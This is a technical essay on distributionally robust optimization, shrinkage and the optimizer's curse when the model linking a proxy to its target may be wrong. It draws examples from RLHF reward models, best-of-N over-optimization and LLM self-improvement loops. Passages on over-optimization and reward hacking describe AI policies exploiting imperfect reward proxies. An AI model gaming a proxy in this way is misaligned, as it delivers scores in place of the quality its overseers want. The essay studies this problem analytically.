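# Distributionally robust optimization when the model linking a proxy to its target may be wrong

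## Why is correcting for noise not enough when the proxy itself is misunderstood?

Distributionally robust optimization is a method for making decisions when the decision-maker does not know which probability model is right. Ordinary optimization picks the option with the highest expected result under a single model. The robust version takes a set of models, calculates each option's expected result under the model that is worst for that option, and picks the option whose worst-case result is highest. This caution might help when people optimize a proxy. They often cannot measure what they want, so they optimize something they can measure and rely on a model of how the two are related, which may be wrong.

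The proxy is the quantity people can measure, and the target is the quantity they want. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team by height alone, with height as the proxy and playing ability as the target. Tall people tend to play better, so the team will beat a random one, but it will play worse than the general trend between height and ability would suggest.

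Language models supply the AI example. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the usual procedure in statistical terms. A policy is a rule that gives, for each prompt, a probability to every possible response; a language model is a policy in this sense. People compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model to their choices, that is, a second network that gives each response a score. In the standard version the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

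$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. A lead of one point means that people prefer A about 73% of the time. Only differences count: adding ten points to every score changes no prediction.

Training then shifts the policy towards responses with high scores. The score is a proxy for quality, and an imperfect one, so developers usually charge the policy for moving away from a reference policy, typically the model as it stood before this stage. They maximize

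$$\text{average score} \;-\; \beta \times \mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{reference policy})$$

where the KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, by the average log ratio of their probabilities, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Most implementations as of 2026 use this penalty, according to Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

A cruder way to optimize a score is to draw N responses to the same prompt and return the one that scores highest. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, did this with a small Llama model on grade-school mathematics problems, where the target is a correct answer. Accuracy rose with N to a peak of 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On a harder set of reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The highest score can only rise as N grows, so past the peak the proxy was rising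 while the target fell. Researchers call this over-optimization, and *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports the same turning point across a wide range of environments and reward functions.

### The optimizer's curse

Even if a proxy's only fault is random error, whoever optimizes it should expect disappointment. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, illustrate this with three options, each worth zero. An analyst estimates each value with an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution, so each estimate is right on average, and then picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, although the option's true value is zero. With thirty options, the gap grows to about two standard deviations, a figure that *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* takes from a standard AI textbook.

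The general argument is short. Write $\theta_i$ for the true value of option $i$, $x_i$ for its unbiased estimate and $i^*$ for the option with the highest estimate. Then

$$E[x_{i^*}] = E[\max_i x_i] \;\ge\; \max_i \theta_i \;\ge\; E[\theta_{i^*}]$$

The bias comes entirely from choosing the option with the highest estimate. The first inequality holds because that estimate is never below the estimate of the truly best option, and the second holds because the chosen option is never worth more than the best one.

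The optimizer's curse shrinks when the options differ clearly in value, because errors then seldom decide the choice. It shrinks less than Smith and Winkler first thought, because a mistake in their simulation made the curse look milder for unequal options. Their *Correction* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced the numbers. When the true values are spaced one standard deviation of error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, up from 0.22 in the original paper. At a spacing of two standard deviations, it is 0.21, up from 0.05, and the analyst picks the best option 92% of the time but still overestimates its value on average.

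The optimizer's curse is a problem with the forecast more than with the decision. As Andrew Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse*, the optimizer may well be choosing correctly, but the naive estimate of what the choice is worth will still be too high.

The same bias appears in AI systems that improve themselves by rewriting their own instructions and keeping whatever scores better on a small test. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, ran such loops with Qwen models and checked the results on 600 separate questions. The final score overstated accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 test items and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

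### What shrinkage corrects

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the true value and to combine it with a prior, a distribution that describes what the analyst expected before measuring anything. Suppose true values follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, and the proxy equals the true value plus independent normal noise of variance $v$. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of a true value $\theta$ after a score of $x$ is proportional to

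$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\theta-m)^2}{2s^2}-\frac{(x-\theta)^2}{2v}\right)$$

Completing the square in $\theta$ gives another normal distribution, with mean

$$m + b\,(x-m), \qquad b=\frac{s^2}{s^2+v}$$

This is called shrinkage, and the factor $b$, which lies between 0 and 1, pulls the score towards the prior mean, more strongly when the noise is large. If the prior has mean 0 and variance 1 and the noise has variance 1, $b$ is one half, and a score of 3 becomes an estimate of 1.5.

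Shrinking the estimates removes the disappointment because it makes them right on average for given scores. The scores determine which option wins, so picking the winner adds no further bias. The original estimates were right on average for given true values, which the analyst doesn't know when choosing.

All of this assumes that the numbers in the model are right. If the noise variance is really 4, then $b$ is one fifth and the score of 3 should shrink to 0.6. The analyst who halves the score to 1.5 is still reporting two and a half times the correct estimate.

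The spread of the scores would reveal an error, since their variance should be 5 rather than 2, but it would not identify the source. A prior variance of 1 with a noise variance of 4 fits that spread exactly as well as a prior variance of 4 with a noise variance of 1, and in the second case the right estimate is 2.4. To tell the two apart, the analyst needs repeated measurements of the same option or an independent observation of the target. The accuracy of shrinkage depends on whether the analyst has the joint distribution of proxy and target right.

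Correcting for noise does not always change which option is chosen. If every option has the same prior and the same noise, the formula lowers all the high scores by the same rule, so their order stays the same. The top-scoring option is still chosen, though its forecast is lower, and the loss from choosing on imperfect information remains. When the prior and noise variances both equal 1, picking the top score gains about 71% as much over an average option as picking with a perfect measure would, with or without shrinkage.

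Correcting for noise can change the ranking when some scores are noisier than others. A score of 3 with noise variance 4 shrinks to 0.6, while a score of 2 with noise variance 1 shrinks only to 1.0, so the lower score should rank higher. *SAGE* (2026), a study of automatic prompt optimization, discounts its own measured gains unevenly in this way. The shape of the noise can matter too. Demski and Garrabrant consider a proxy that equals a standard normal target plus or minus 10, with even odds. A reading of 11 then almost certainly means a target near 1, and a reading of −8 means a target near 2, so applying Bayes' rule reverses their order.

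Shrinkage also affects whether to act at all when the alternative is a status quo of known value. In Hu and Tang's loops, most rewrites after the first made the instructions worse. If rewrites lower accuracy by 5 points on average, and noise and true effects have equal variance, their formula accepts a rewrite only if it measures more than 5 points better than the current version. In one check with 16 test items, the average measured advantage of the winning rewrites was 5 points off, and shrinkage brought it to within 0.6 points of the truth. Over whole runs, though, acceptance rules built on the same Bayesian model did no better than keeping any rewrite that scored higher. The model assumes fresh test items at each step, but the loops, like most such systems, reused theirs. For rewrites that replaced an already selected version, the model predicted an overstatement of 9.7 points, but the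 actual overstatement was 5.2. Hu and Tang did not establish that this mismatch was why the Bayesian rules did no better, but it shows how a model that is accurate for one choice can become inaccurate a few choices later.

### An unknown number and a wrong model

Not knowing the noise variance is uncertainty about a parameter inside a correct model, which Bayesian statistics handles routinely. Suppose the variance is either 1 or 4, and the analyst considers both equally likely. A score of 3 is more than twice as likely under the larger variance, so seeing it raises the probability of 4 to about 71%, and the combined estimate of the target is about 0.86. The analyst can update these probabilities again with further evidence.

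Misspecification is a different problem from noise. A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters describes the true relation between proxy and target. This statistical meaning is more useful here than the broader one some writers on AI use. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), for example, applies the word to any reward that fails to rank outputs as the true objective would, which random noise alone can cause.

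Suppose a thousand options have true values with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise variance is 1 for 990 of them and 100 for the other ten, but the analyst doesn't know this and corrects every score as if the noise variance were 1, which halves it. The highest score among the 990 will be around 4.6, and that option is worth about 2.3. The highest among the other ten will be around 15, so the analyst picks that option and expects a value of nearly 8, but it is worth about 0.15 on average. The correction is right for 99% of the options, but choosing the highest score selects one for which it is wrong.

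Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, makes the general point that the Bayesian remedy needs a correct prior and correct noise estimates, and that a search over a very wide space will tend to find any flaws in them. In this example, misspecification harms the decision as well as the forecast.

The natural response to a wrong model is a more flexible one. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) applies a method to product experiments at Meta that lets the width of the prior differ between experiments. In simulations with a wrong prior mean, true effects with heavier tails than the prior allowed, or selection on a second quantity that the analysis ignored, its estimates were always more accurate than the raw ones. On 167 real experiments that the company had run twice, the average error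 (in thousandths) was 1.28 for raw estimates, 1.12 for ordinary shrinkage and 1.01 for the flexible version. An imperfect model can therefore be useful, but these experiments could be repeated to see how far off the first estimate was. A developer who optimizes a reward model often has no comparable way to check the result against the target.

Demski and Garrabrant at first described the curse as the easiest proxy failure to beat, using Bayesian estimation. They added that the calculation is often infeasible and should be trusted only if one of the hypotheses under consideration is true. Demski later withdrew even this qualified claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), arguing that a Bayesian estimate avoids predictable disappointment only when judged by its own prior. If the truth lies outside the hypotheses, an observer may see that the estimates are repeatedly too high, and updating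 won't necessarily correct them. He prefers methods that guarantee calibration, meaning that nobody could improve the estimates by systematically adjusting them up or down. But those methods learn from a track record, and there is almost no track record for extreme scores.

Demski also doubts that including the correct objective in a mixture is enough. If its weight is below one half, the option that maximizes the average may sacrifice it entirely to score higher on the others. Stuart Armstrong, whose proposal Demski was criticizing, replied that one can define the space of objectives so broadly that it must contain the correct one, and that the loss will be limited if the correct objective falls steeply when something essential is missing. The second claim is an assumption about what people value, and it may hold. The first is harder to accept, because a space broad enough to contain the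 correct objective for certain is also likely to be too broad to compute with, and Armstrong gives no test for whether anything is missing.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens.

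Regressional failure is the optimizer's curse. Selecting on a proxy that equals the target plus noise also selects for noise, as with the team drafted by height.

In extremal failure, optimization reaches a region where the proxy's usual relation to the target no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so using the relation between readings and damage that held in ordinary weather would underestimate the damage from a storm.

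Causal failure occurs when someone changes the proxy without changing the target. For example, a teacher who alters students' grades raises the measure of learning without teaching them anything.

The adversarial kind requires a second party with its own aims. In a story from colonial India that may be a legend, the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

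Shrinkage addresses the regressional form if the noise model is right. A Bayesian could in principle also cover the extremal form with a prior that describes how the relation changes at high scores, but Demski and Garrabrant doubt that a prior can account for the faults of proposals that a search has selected to score well under the same prior. Even perfect knowledge of the observed joint distribution does not help against the causal form. If $b$ is one half, a pupil whose grade is two points higher has learned one point more on average, but a teacher who raises a pupil's grade by two points does not increase what the pupil has learned. When an adversary chooses the errors, their distribution depends on the selection rule, so Demski looks to randomized choice for that case.

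In the mathematics experiment, accuracy fell by almost eight points as N grew. This could not happen under the normal model with equal noise, where the highest score is always the best bet, so accuracy can flatten but not fall. Shrinking every score by a common factor would not have changed which answers were selected, so accuracy would still have been 71.5%.

We cannot tell from the curve alone which mechanism was at work. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that noise with heavy enough tails can also make further optimization useless or harmful. Yu and colleagues blame answers unlike those on which the reward model had learned to score. Their evidence is that accuracy at N = 512 rose to 81.1% when they subtracted a penalty for how unusual each answer looked.

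## How does distributionally robust optimization work, and when does it cover more than noise?

Shrinkage works from a single model of proxy and target, and distributionally robust optimization (DRO) replaces that model with a set. Write $f(a,Z)$ for the value of option $a$ when an uncertain quantity turns out to be $Z$, and $\mathcal{P}$ for the ambiguity set, the probability distributions of $Z$ that the decision-maker wants to guard against. DRO solves

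$$\max_{a}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ E_P[f(a,Z)]$$

Papers usually minimize a loss instead, which is the same problem with the signs reversed. The problem can be pictured as a game in which the decision-maker picks an option and an adversary then picks the distribution in $\mathcal{P}$ under which that option does worst. The adversary is only a way to describe the inner minimum.

Suppose a risky option pays 10 with probability 90% and nothing otherwise, while a safe option always pays 8.5. The risky option's expected payoff under this model is 9, so it is the better choice. If the ambiguity set also contains models in which the chance of failure is as high as 20%, the risky option's worst-case expected payoff is 8, and distributionally robust optimization chooses the safe option.

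*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024), a survey of the field, places DRO between two older methods. If the set contains a single distribution, DRO reduces to ordinary expected-value optimization. If it contains every distribution over the possible outcomes, the adversary puts all the probability on the worst outcome, and DRO reduces to robust optimization, which ignores probabilities. Most cases of interest lie between these extremes, where the result depends on which distributions the set contains.

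### What each kind of set lets the adversary do

The oldest ambiguity sets fix a few moments of the distribution, such as its mean and variance. In 1958 Herbert Scarf studied a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only these two moments of demand. The adversary may choose any distribution that matches them. Under a normal distribution, an outcome lands three or more standard deviations from the mean about 0.27% of the time. An adversary bound only by the mean and variance can raise this to about 11% by putting one eighteenth of the probability exactly three standard deviations out on each side and the rest at the mean.

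A set of this kind can include very unfavorable distribution shapes and still offer no protection against bias. If the payoff is the uncertain quantity itself, fixing the mean fixes the expected payoff, and the adversary cannot change it. An analyst who fixes the mean at the average proxy score has assumed that the proxy is right on average. Some versions remove this problem by letting the mean vary within a region, but the analyst must then specify how large the region is.

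Kuhn and colleagues add that very different distributions can share the same moments, so these sets include some distributions that plentiful data would rule out. Researchers therefore turned to balls, which contain every distribution within a given distance (the radius) of a central one. The centre is often the empirical distribution, which gives each of $n$ observations probability $1/n$.

KL and chi-squared balls let the adversary reweight outcomes. Both measure how far the new probability $p_i$ of each outcome departs from its probability $q_i$ at the centre, using a formula of the form

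$$\sum_i q_i\,\phi\!\left(\frac{p_i}{q_i}\right)$$

with $\phi(t)=t\log t$ for KL and $\phi(t)=(t-1)^2$ for chi-squared, as in *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026). Doubling the risky option's chance of failure from 10% to 20% uses up 0.044 of KL radius or 0.111 of chi-squared radius. The two differ more when a rare outcome becomes common. Raising a one-in-a-thousand outcome to one in ten uses 0.37 of KL radius but 9.8 of chi-squared radius, because the second measure squares the hundredfold ratio. A chi-squared ball therefore guards less against rare disasters than a KL ball that allows the same everyday errors.

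Neither kind of reweighting can produce an outcome to which the centre gives no probability. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) describes this as a well-known shortcoming and uses it to motivate a ball based on the Wasserstein distance. If distributions are pictured as piles of sand, this distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into another, where work is the amount moved times the distance it moves. The adversary can therefore move outcomes as well as reweight them. With a radius of 1, it can shift 10% of the probability from a payoff of 10 to a payoff of 0, or 5% from 10 to −10, a loss that the central model does not contain.

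If moving the outcome by one unit never changes the payoff by more than $L$, the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball of radius $r$ lowers the expected payoff by at most $L \times r$. However, the analyst has to choose how to measure the distance between outcomes, which is straightforward for payoffs in money but much less clear for essays.

### The worst case in a KL ball

The KL ball has a worst case that one can derive in a few lines. Let $P_0$ be the centre, and write $f$ for the payoff of a fixed option. The adversary wants the lowest $E_P[f]$ with $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)\le r$. Replace the limit by a price $\lambda>0$ on each unit of divergence, and define a tilted distribution $P_\lambda$ by multiplying the central probability of each outcome by $e^{-f/\lambda}$ and rescaling so that the total is one. Writing out the logarithms gives

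$$E_P[f]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)=\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\lambda)-\lambda\log E_{P_0}\!\left[e^{-f/\lambda}\right]$$

Only the first term on the right depends on $P$. It is never negative, and it is zero when $P=P_\lambda$, so the adversary's best reply to the price $\lambda$ is the tilted distribution. For any $P$ inside the ball, $\lambda(\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)-r)$ is zero or negative, so every price gives a lower bound on the expected payoff. The bound is exact at the price for which $P_\lambda$ lies on the edge of the ball. Hence

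$$\min_{\mathrm{KL}(P\|P_0)\le r}E_P[f]=\max_{\lambda>0}\left\{-\lambda\log E_{P_0}\!\left[e^{-f/\lambda}\right]-\lambda r\right\}$$

This is the KL dual. It replaces a search over all distributions with a search over one number. (If the ball is so large that the adversary can put everything on the worst outcome, the bound becomes exact only as the price falls to zero.)

In the example of the risky option, a dual variable of 12.3 multiplies the odds of failure by $e^{10/12.3}=2.25$, from 1:9 to 1:4. The first term of the dual is then 8.55 and the second is 0.55, so the worst-case expected payoff is $8.55-0.55=8$. Tilting makes every bad outcome more likely and every good one less likely, by a factor that depends exponentially on the payoff. The same identity with the sign of $f$ reversed solves the training objective with a KL penalty, where the best policy multiplies the reference probability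 of each response by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$.

If the payoff is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expression in braces is

$$\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda}-\lambda r$$

It is largest at $\lambda=\sigma/\sqrt{2r}$, where it equals

$$\mu-\sigma\sqrt{2r}$$

So the penalty is the standard deviation times the square root of twice the radius. The worst-case distribution is again normal, with the same standard deviation but a shifted mean. A shift of $\delta$ in the mean needs a radius of $\delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$, so doubling the shift quadruples the radius. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (Balsubramani, 2026) shows that the same expression holds approximately for payoffs that are not normal when the shift is small.

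### Out-of-sample disappointment

*From Data to Decisions* (Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2017) justifies choosing a KL ball over other possible sets with a theorem about forecasts. The paper defines out-of-sample disappointment as the probability, over random draws of the data, that an option is worse in expectation than its forecast. Unlike the average disappointment in the optimizer's curse, this probability measures how often the forecast is too optimistic, not by how much.

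A forecast that reports the sample average disappoints about half the time, even for a single option fixed in advance and however large the sample. To disappoint less often, the forecast must be deliberately low. Van Parys and colleagues require the probability of disappointment to fall at least as fast as $e^{-rn}$ as the sample size $n$ grows, whatever the true distribution. Among the rules that meet this requirement and depend continuously on the observed frequencies, the one that lowers its forecasts least forecasts the worst case over a KL ball of radius $r$ around the data. Any rule that gives a more favourable forecast, for even one option and one possible data set, fails to meet the required rate under some true distribution.

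The guarantee follows from Sanov's theorem. The forecast can disappoint only if the true distribution lies outside the ball, and the chance that the observed frequencies differ that much from the true distribution falls like $e^{-rn}$. Whether the true distribution lies in the ball does not depend on which option the decision-maker picks, so the guarantee also holds for an option chosen after looking at the data. This is why these researchers describe DRO as a remedy for the optimizer's curse.

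The exact bound for a finite sample is looser. It is $(n+1)^d e^{-rn}$, where $d$ is the number of possible outcomes. With two outcomes and a thousand observations, getting this bound below 5% requires a radius of about 0.017, which means a margin of nearly six standard errors.

The ball in Van Parys and colleagues also measures KL in the opposite direction from the one that produces tilting. It limits $\mathrm{KL}(P_0\,\|\,P)$, where $P_0$ is the data distribution. The difference is large when some possible outcome has not yet occurred. If every trial so far has succeeded, a tilting ball of any radius contains only the distribution in which success is certain, while their ball, with a radius of 0.05, includes failure rates up to 4.9%. For small radii, and when every possible outcome has appeared in the data, the two balls give the same penalty, $\sigma\sqrt{2r}$. The theorem assumes finitely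 many outcomes. Without some such limit, the reversed ball is useless for forecasting, because adding a tiny probability of an arbitrarily large loss barely increases the divergence, so the worst case is unbounded.

The optimality result also assumes independent draws from the distribution that determines the payoff. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Markovian Data* (Li, Sutter and Kuhn, 2021) proves similar guarantees for data from a Markov chain, in which each observation depends on the previous one. But the observations still come from the process whose average the decision-maker wants to know. A developer who collects reward-model scores instead observes the proxy.

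### A radius for noise and a radius for bias

Statisticians have a standard way to set the radius. For an expected value, twice the sample size times the KL distance behaves in large samples like a squared standard normal variable, which stays below 3.84 with probability 95%. Half of 3.84 is 1.92, so the radius is $1.92/n$, and the penalty is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\times\frac{1.92}{n}}=1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

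This is 1.96 standard errors, so the robust forecast is the lower end of an ordinary 95% confidence interval. A fixed option falls below it about 2.5% of the time.

That ball is too small to reliably contain the true distribution. With ten possible outcomes, containing it 95% of the time requires a radius of about $8.5/n$, which gives a penalty of 4.1 standard errors. As Balsubramani notes, the smaller ball still provides the statistical guarantee even if it rarely or never contains the true distribution. But the 2.5% figure applies to an option fixed in advance. If thirty options are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest lower limit exceeds the true value 53% of the time, so an analyst who plans to pick the option with the highest limit needs a larger radius.

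Both radii shrink in proportion to $1/n$. This is appropriate if noise is the only problem, because the sample average is right with enough data and any remaining penalty would only do harm. Li, Sutter and Kuhn prove that their worst-case forecast converges to the true value if the radius goes to zero no faster than $1/n$. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) derives a Wasserstein radius that also goes to zero as calibration data accumulate.

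Now suppose the proxy is biased. A reward model scores $n$ responses from a policy, and the scores have standard deviation $\sigma$, but the policy's true quality is on average $0.5\sigma$ lower than its score. By the formula for a shift in the mean, a ball centered on the proxy's distribution needs a radius of $0.5^2/2=0.125$ to include a distribution with the correct mean. This radius does not depend on $n$, because scoring more responses with the same reward model does not change its bias.

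The table shows what happens if the developer uses the statistical radius anyway, assuming normally distributed scores with a known standard deviation. The last two columns give the probability that the policy performs worse than the robust forecast.

| Scores | Statistical radius | Penalty | Disappointment, no bias | Disappointment, bias of 0.5σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.98σ | 2.5% | 17% |
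| 15 | 0.128 | 0.51σ | 2.5% | 49% |
| 100 | 0.019 | 0.20σ | 2.5% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.0019 | 0.06σ | 2.5% | nearly 100% |

With up to 15 scores, the statistical radius happens to be large enough to cover the bias. With 16 or more it is too small, and with a thousand it is one sixty-fifth of the size needed. The ball then excludes the true distribution, and the actual result is almost certain to be worse than the forecast. More data makes the guarantee worse because it shrinks the penalty but not the bias.

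A constant radius of 0.125 removes the bias from the forecast but leaves nothing to cover the noise, so the forecast still disappoints half the time. To bring that rate back to 2.5% with a thousand scores, the penalty has to cover a shift of 0.5 standard deviations for the bias plus 0.062 for the noise, which takes a radius of 0.158. Adding the two separate radii gives only 0.127, which is too small because the radius grows with the square of the total shift.

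The same formula, $\mu-\sigma\sqrt{2r}$, therefore serves two purposes. When the radius shrinks like $1/n$, the formula is a confidence limit that corrects for having too few observations. The radius must stay above zero as data accumulate if the formula is to correct for observing the wrong quantity. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports that most existing guarantees on the performance of DRO decisions need the radius to vanish, which makes the method a tool against overfitting and not against sizeable shifts.

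Li and colleagues bound the excess loss of a decision that someone trains on one distribution and uses under another. For a Wasserstein ball of radius $r$ the bound has the form

$$L\times(\text{distance from the ball to the distribution in use})+C(r)+\text{terms that do not depend on } r$$

As the ball grows towards the new distribution, the first term falls and the cost of caution, $C(r)$, rises. They find DRO preferable to a rival method called robust satisficing when the decision-maker knows the size of the shift but not its direction, and so can use that size as the radius. They also say that reliable learning under arbitrary shifts is generally impossible without information about the shift beyond the training sample.

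Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that DRO needs a set containing the true distribution, and that building one from finite data generally requires further assumptions about that distribution. In the biased reward model example, no number of scores would reveal the 0.125. It has to come from another source, such as a sample of responses that people have judged directly, and how to choose it in practice is a separate problem.

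Even a constant KL radius protects against bias only in proportion to the spread of the scores. Suppose a policy's scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 and every score is one point too high. A radius of 0.125 lowers the forecast by only 0.05, and covering the full error requires a radius of 50. If all the scores are identical, a KL ball of any radius changes nothing, because it can only reweight the existing scores. A Wasserstein ball of radius 1 would cover the error whatever the spread, because it can move every score down by a point. The KL ball is therefore a poor fit for a reward model that is consistently wrong about some kind of response, which is a realistic worry.

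### How a worst case differs from shrinkage

Shrinkage is meant to give a forecast that is right on average, while a worst-case forecast is meant to be seldom too high, so it usually corrects too far. In the earlier example of three options each worth zero, subtracting 1.96 standard errors turns the average winning estimate of 0.85 into −1.11, a larger error in the other direction. With a thousand such options, the highest estimate averages 3.24, and the same penalty leaves it 1.28 too high because the penalty does not depend on the number of options. Shrinkage with the right prior would return zero in both cases, since under that prior the options do not differ.

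The overshoot also appears when the proxy is biased. A radius of 0.125 lowers the forecast by half a standard deviation whether the proxy overstates the target by that much, by less or not at all. If the proxy understates the target by half a standard deviation, the robust forecast is a full standard deviation too low. DRO doesn't estimate the bias, so a decision-maker who can estimate it does better to subtract it and use the ambiguity set only for the remaining uncertainty.

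Subtracting the same penalty from every option leaves their order unchanged, just as uniform shrinkage does. Using the worst case can change the order when uncertainty differs between options. In the earlier example, one option has a score of 3 with noise variance 4, and the other has a score of 2 with noise variance 1. Their lower limits at 1.96 standard errors are −0.92 and 0.04, so DRO picks the option with the lower score, as shrinkage does. The two methods can disagree when scores are poor. If both options score −1, shrinkage towards a prior mean of 0 with variance 1 gives −0.2 for the noisier option and −0.5 for the other, so it favours the noisier one. The worst cases are −4.92 and −2.96, so DRO picks the less noisy one.

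DRO also favours spreading a decision over several options when that is possible. Suppose two investments have estimated returns of 2 and 1.9, with independent errors of standard deviation 1. An investor who maximizes a shrunken forecast puts all the money in the first. If the worst case is taken as 1.96 standard errors below the estimate, it is 0.04 for the first investment and 0.56 for an equal split, which does better because independent errors partly cancel. Kuhn and colleagues report that, with Wasserstein balls, dividing capital equally among all the assets becomes optimal as the radius grows without bound.

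None of this helps when the decision-maker does not know which options have the least reliable estimates. In the earlier example of a thousand options, ten had a noise variance of 100, but the analyst assumed 1 for all. The analyst's model gives every option the same remaining uncertainty, so a KL ball around it penalizes every option equally, and the winner is still one of the ten. A radius of almost 60 would lower the winner's forecast from nearly 8 to its true value, but the analyst would still pick it unless a safe alternative was available. To change the ranking, the ambiguity set has to allow larger errors for those ten options than for the other 990, and the analyst does not know that they differ.

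## How do Bayesians and economists guard against all their models being wrong?

Nobody can state a prior exactly, so a decision is fragile if a slightly different prior would change it. A Bayesian who distrusts a prior can replace it with a set of priors and consider the worst of them, which statisticians call robust Bayesian analysis. Watson and Holmes (2015), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, date the idea to the early 1950s and its most active period to the 1980s and early 1990s.

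### Sets of priors

One common set is the contamination class. The analyst states a base prior $\pi_0$ and allows for a share $\varepsilon$ of it to be wrong:

$$\Gamma=\{(1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_0+\varepsilon\,\nu\}$$

where $\nu$ ranges over some collection of other priors. Take the earlier option with a score of 3, a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and noise variance 1. Shrinkage gives an estimate of 1.5. If 10% of the prior can be anything at all, the estimate can lie anywhere from about 1.42 to 2.70. The range is lopsided because a score of 3 is surprising under the base prior, so a contaminating prior that expects high values quickly gains weight. Statisticians usually restrict $\nu$, for example to priors with a single peak.

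Gamma-minimax is the rule of choosing the option with the best worst-case expected result over the priors in such a set $\Gamma$. The original version averages over the data the analyst might see, while a conditional version uses the data actually observed. The conditional version values the option above at 1.42, so an analyst using it would prefer a sure 1.45.

The analysis still uses the same noise model for every prior in $\Gamma$. If the noise variance is really 4, the right estimate under the base prior is 0.6, which lies outside the range. Watson and Holmes note that this literature typically treats the distribution of the data, given the true value, as known. In *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, a comment on their paper, Robert and Rousseau (2016) likewise describe the older work as protection against the prior rather than against the model.

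More data can make a wrong model's conclusions look robust. Suppose the analyst measures one option 100 times and the scores average 3, but the proxy always overstates the target by 2, so the true value is 1. Priors with variance 1 and means anywhere from −1 to 1 then give estimates between 2.96 and 2.98. The estimate looks robust because it barely changes with the prior, but it is nearly three times the true value. Varying the prior shows how much the estimate depends on the analyst's prior beliefs within a family of models, but it cannot reveal that the family leaves out the truth.

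### Max-min and the multiplier rule

Economists came to use sets of priors through the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and another holds 100 red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Drawing a red ball pays $100. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn, and they still prefer it when blue is the winning colour. No single prior supports both choices, because if red has less than an even chance in the second urn, blue has more.

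In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler accounted for it with max-min expected utility. Write $f$ for an option's payoff, measured in utility, and $Q$ for a set of probability distributions. The value of the option is

$$V(f)=\min_{q\in Q}E_q[f]$$

If the second urn may hold anything from 40% to 60% red balls, a bet on either colour is worth $40 there and $50 at the first urn. This worst-case formula matches the objective in distributionally robust optimization. Abraham Wald used a similar rule in 1950, and his theory assumed that the correct model was among those considered.

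Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who brought ideas from control engineering into macroeconomics, dropped that assumption. Their decision-maker has one model $q$ that fits past data well and suspects that it is wrong in some unspecified way. Hansen and Sargent (2005), in *Recursive robust estimation and control without commitment*, let an adversary pick any distribution $p$ at a price $\lambda$ per unit of KL divergence:

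$$\min_{p}\left\{E_p[f]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right\}=-\lambda\log E_q\!\left[e^{-f/\lambda}\right]$$

This is the multiplier criterion, and the right-hand side is the KL dual with the penalty weight $\lambda$ fixed instead of the radius. The more a decision-maker fears that the model is misspecified, the lower they set $\lambda$.

Hansen and Sargent chose KL because a distribution at a small KL distance from $q$ is hard to distinguish statistically from $q$, so the criterion guards against errors that the analyst could easily have missed. A summary printed with the paper gives an example from 2003, when interest rates and inflation were so low that central banks feared deflation. With interest rates near zero, falling prices raise the real cost of borrowing, which slows the economy and can push prices down further. A model that forecast well in normal times might have given disastrous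 advice then. If a model is wrong only in such conditions, the error adds little to the KL divergence while those conditions are rare, but the divergence becomes large once the economy enters them.

### Structured models and a protective belt

Decision-makers often have several models and don't believe any of them is exactly right. A government choosing a climate policy, for instance, may consult several climate models, all of them simplifications. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, call such models structured because each has a scientific or economic rationale. All other distributions, which have no such rationale, are unstructured and serve only to describe how the structured models could be wrong.

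The proposed criterion lets the adversary choose any distribution but charges for its distance from the nearest structured model:

$$V(f)=\min_{p}\left\{E_p[f]+\lambda\min_{q\in Q}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right\}=\min_{q\in Q}\left\{-\lambda\log E_q\!\left[e^{-f/\lambda}\right]\right\}$$

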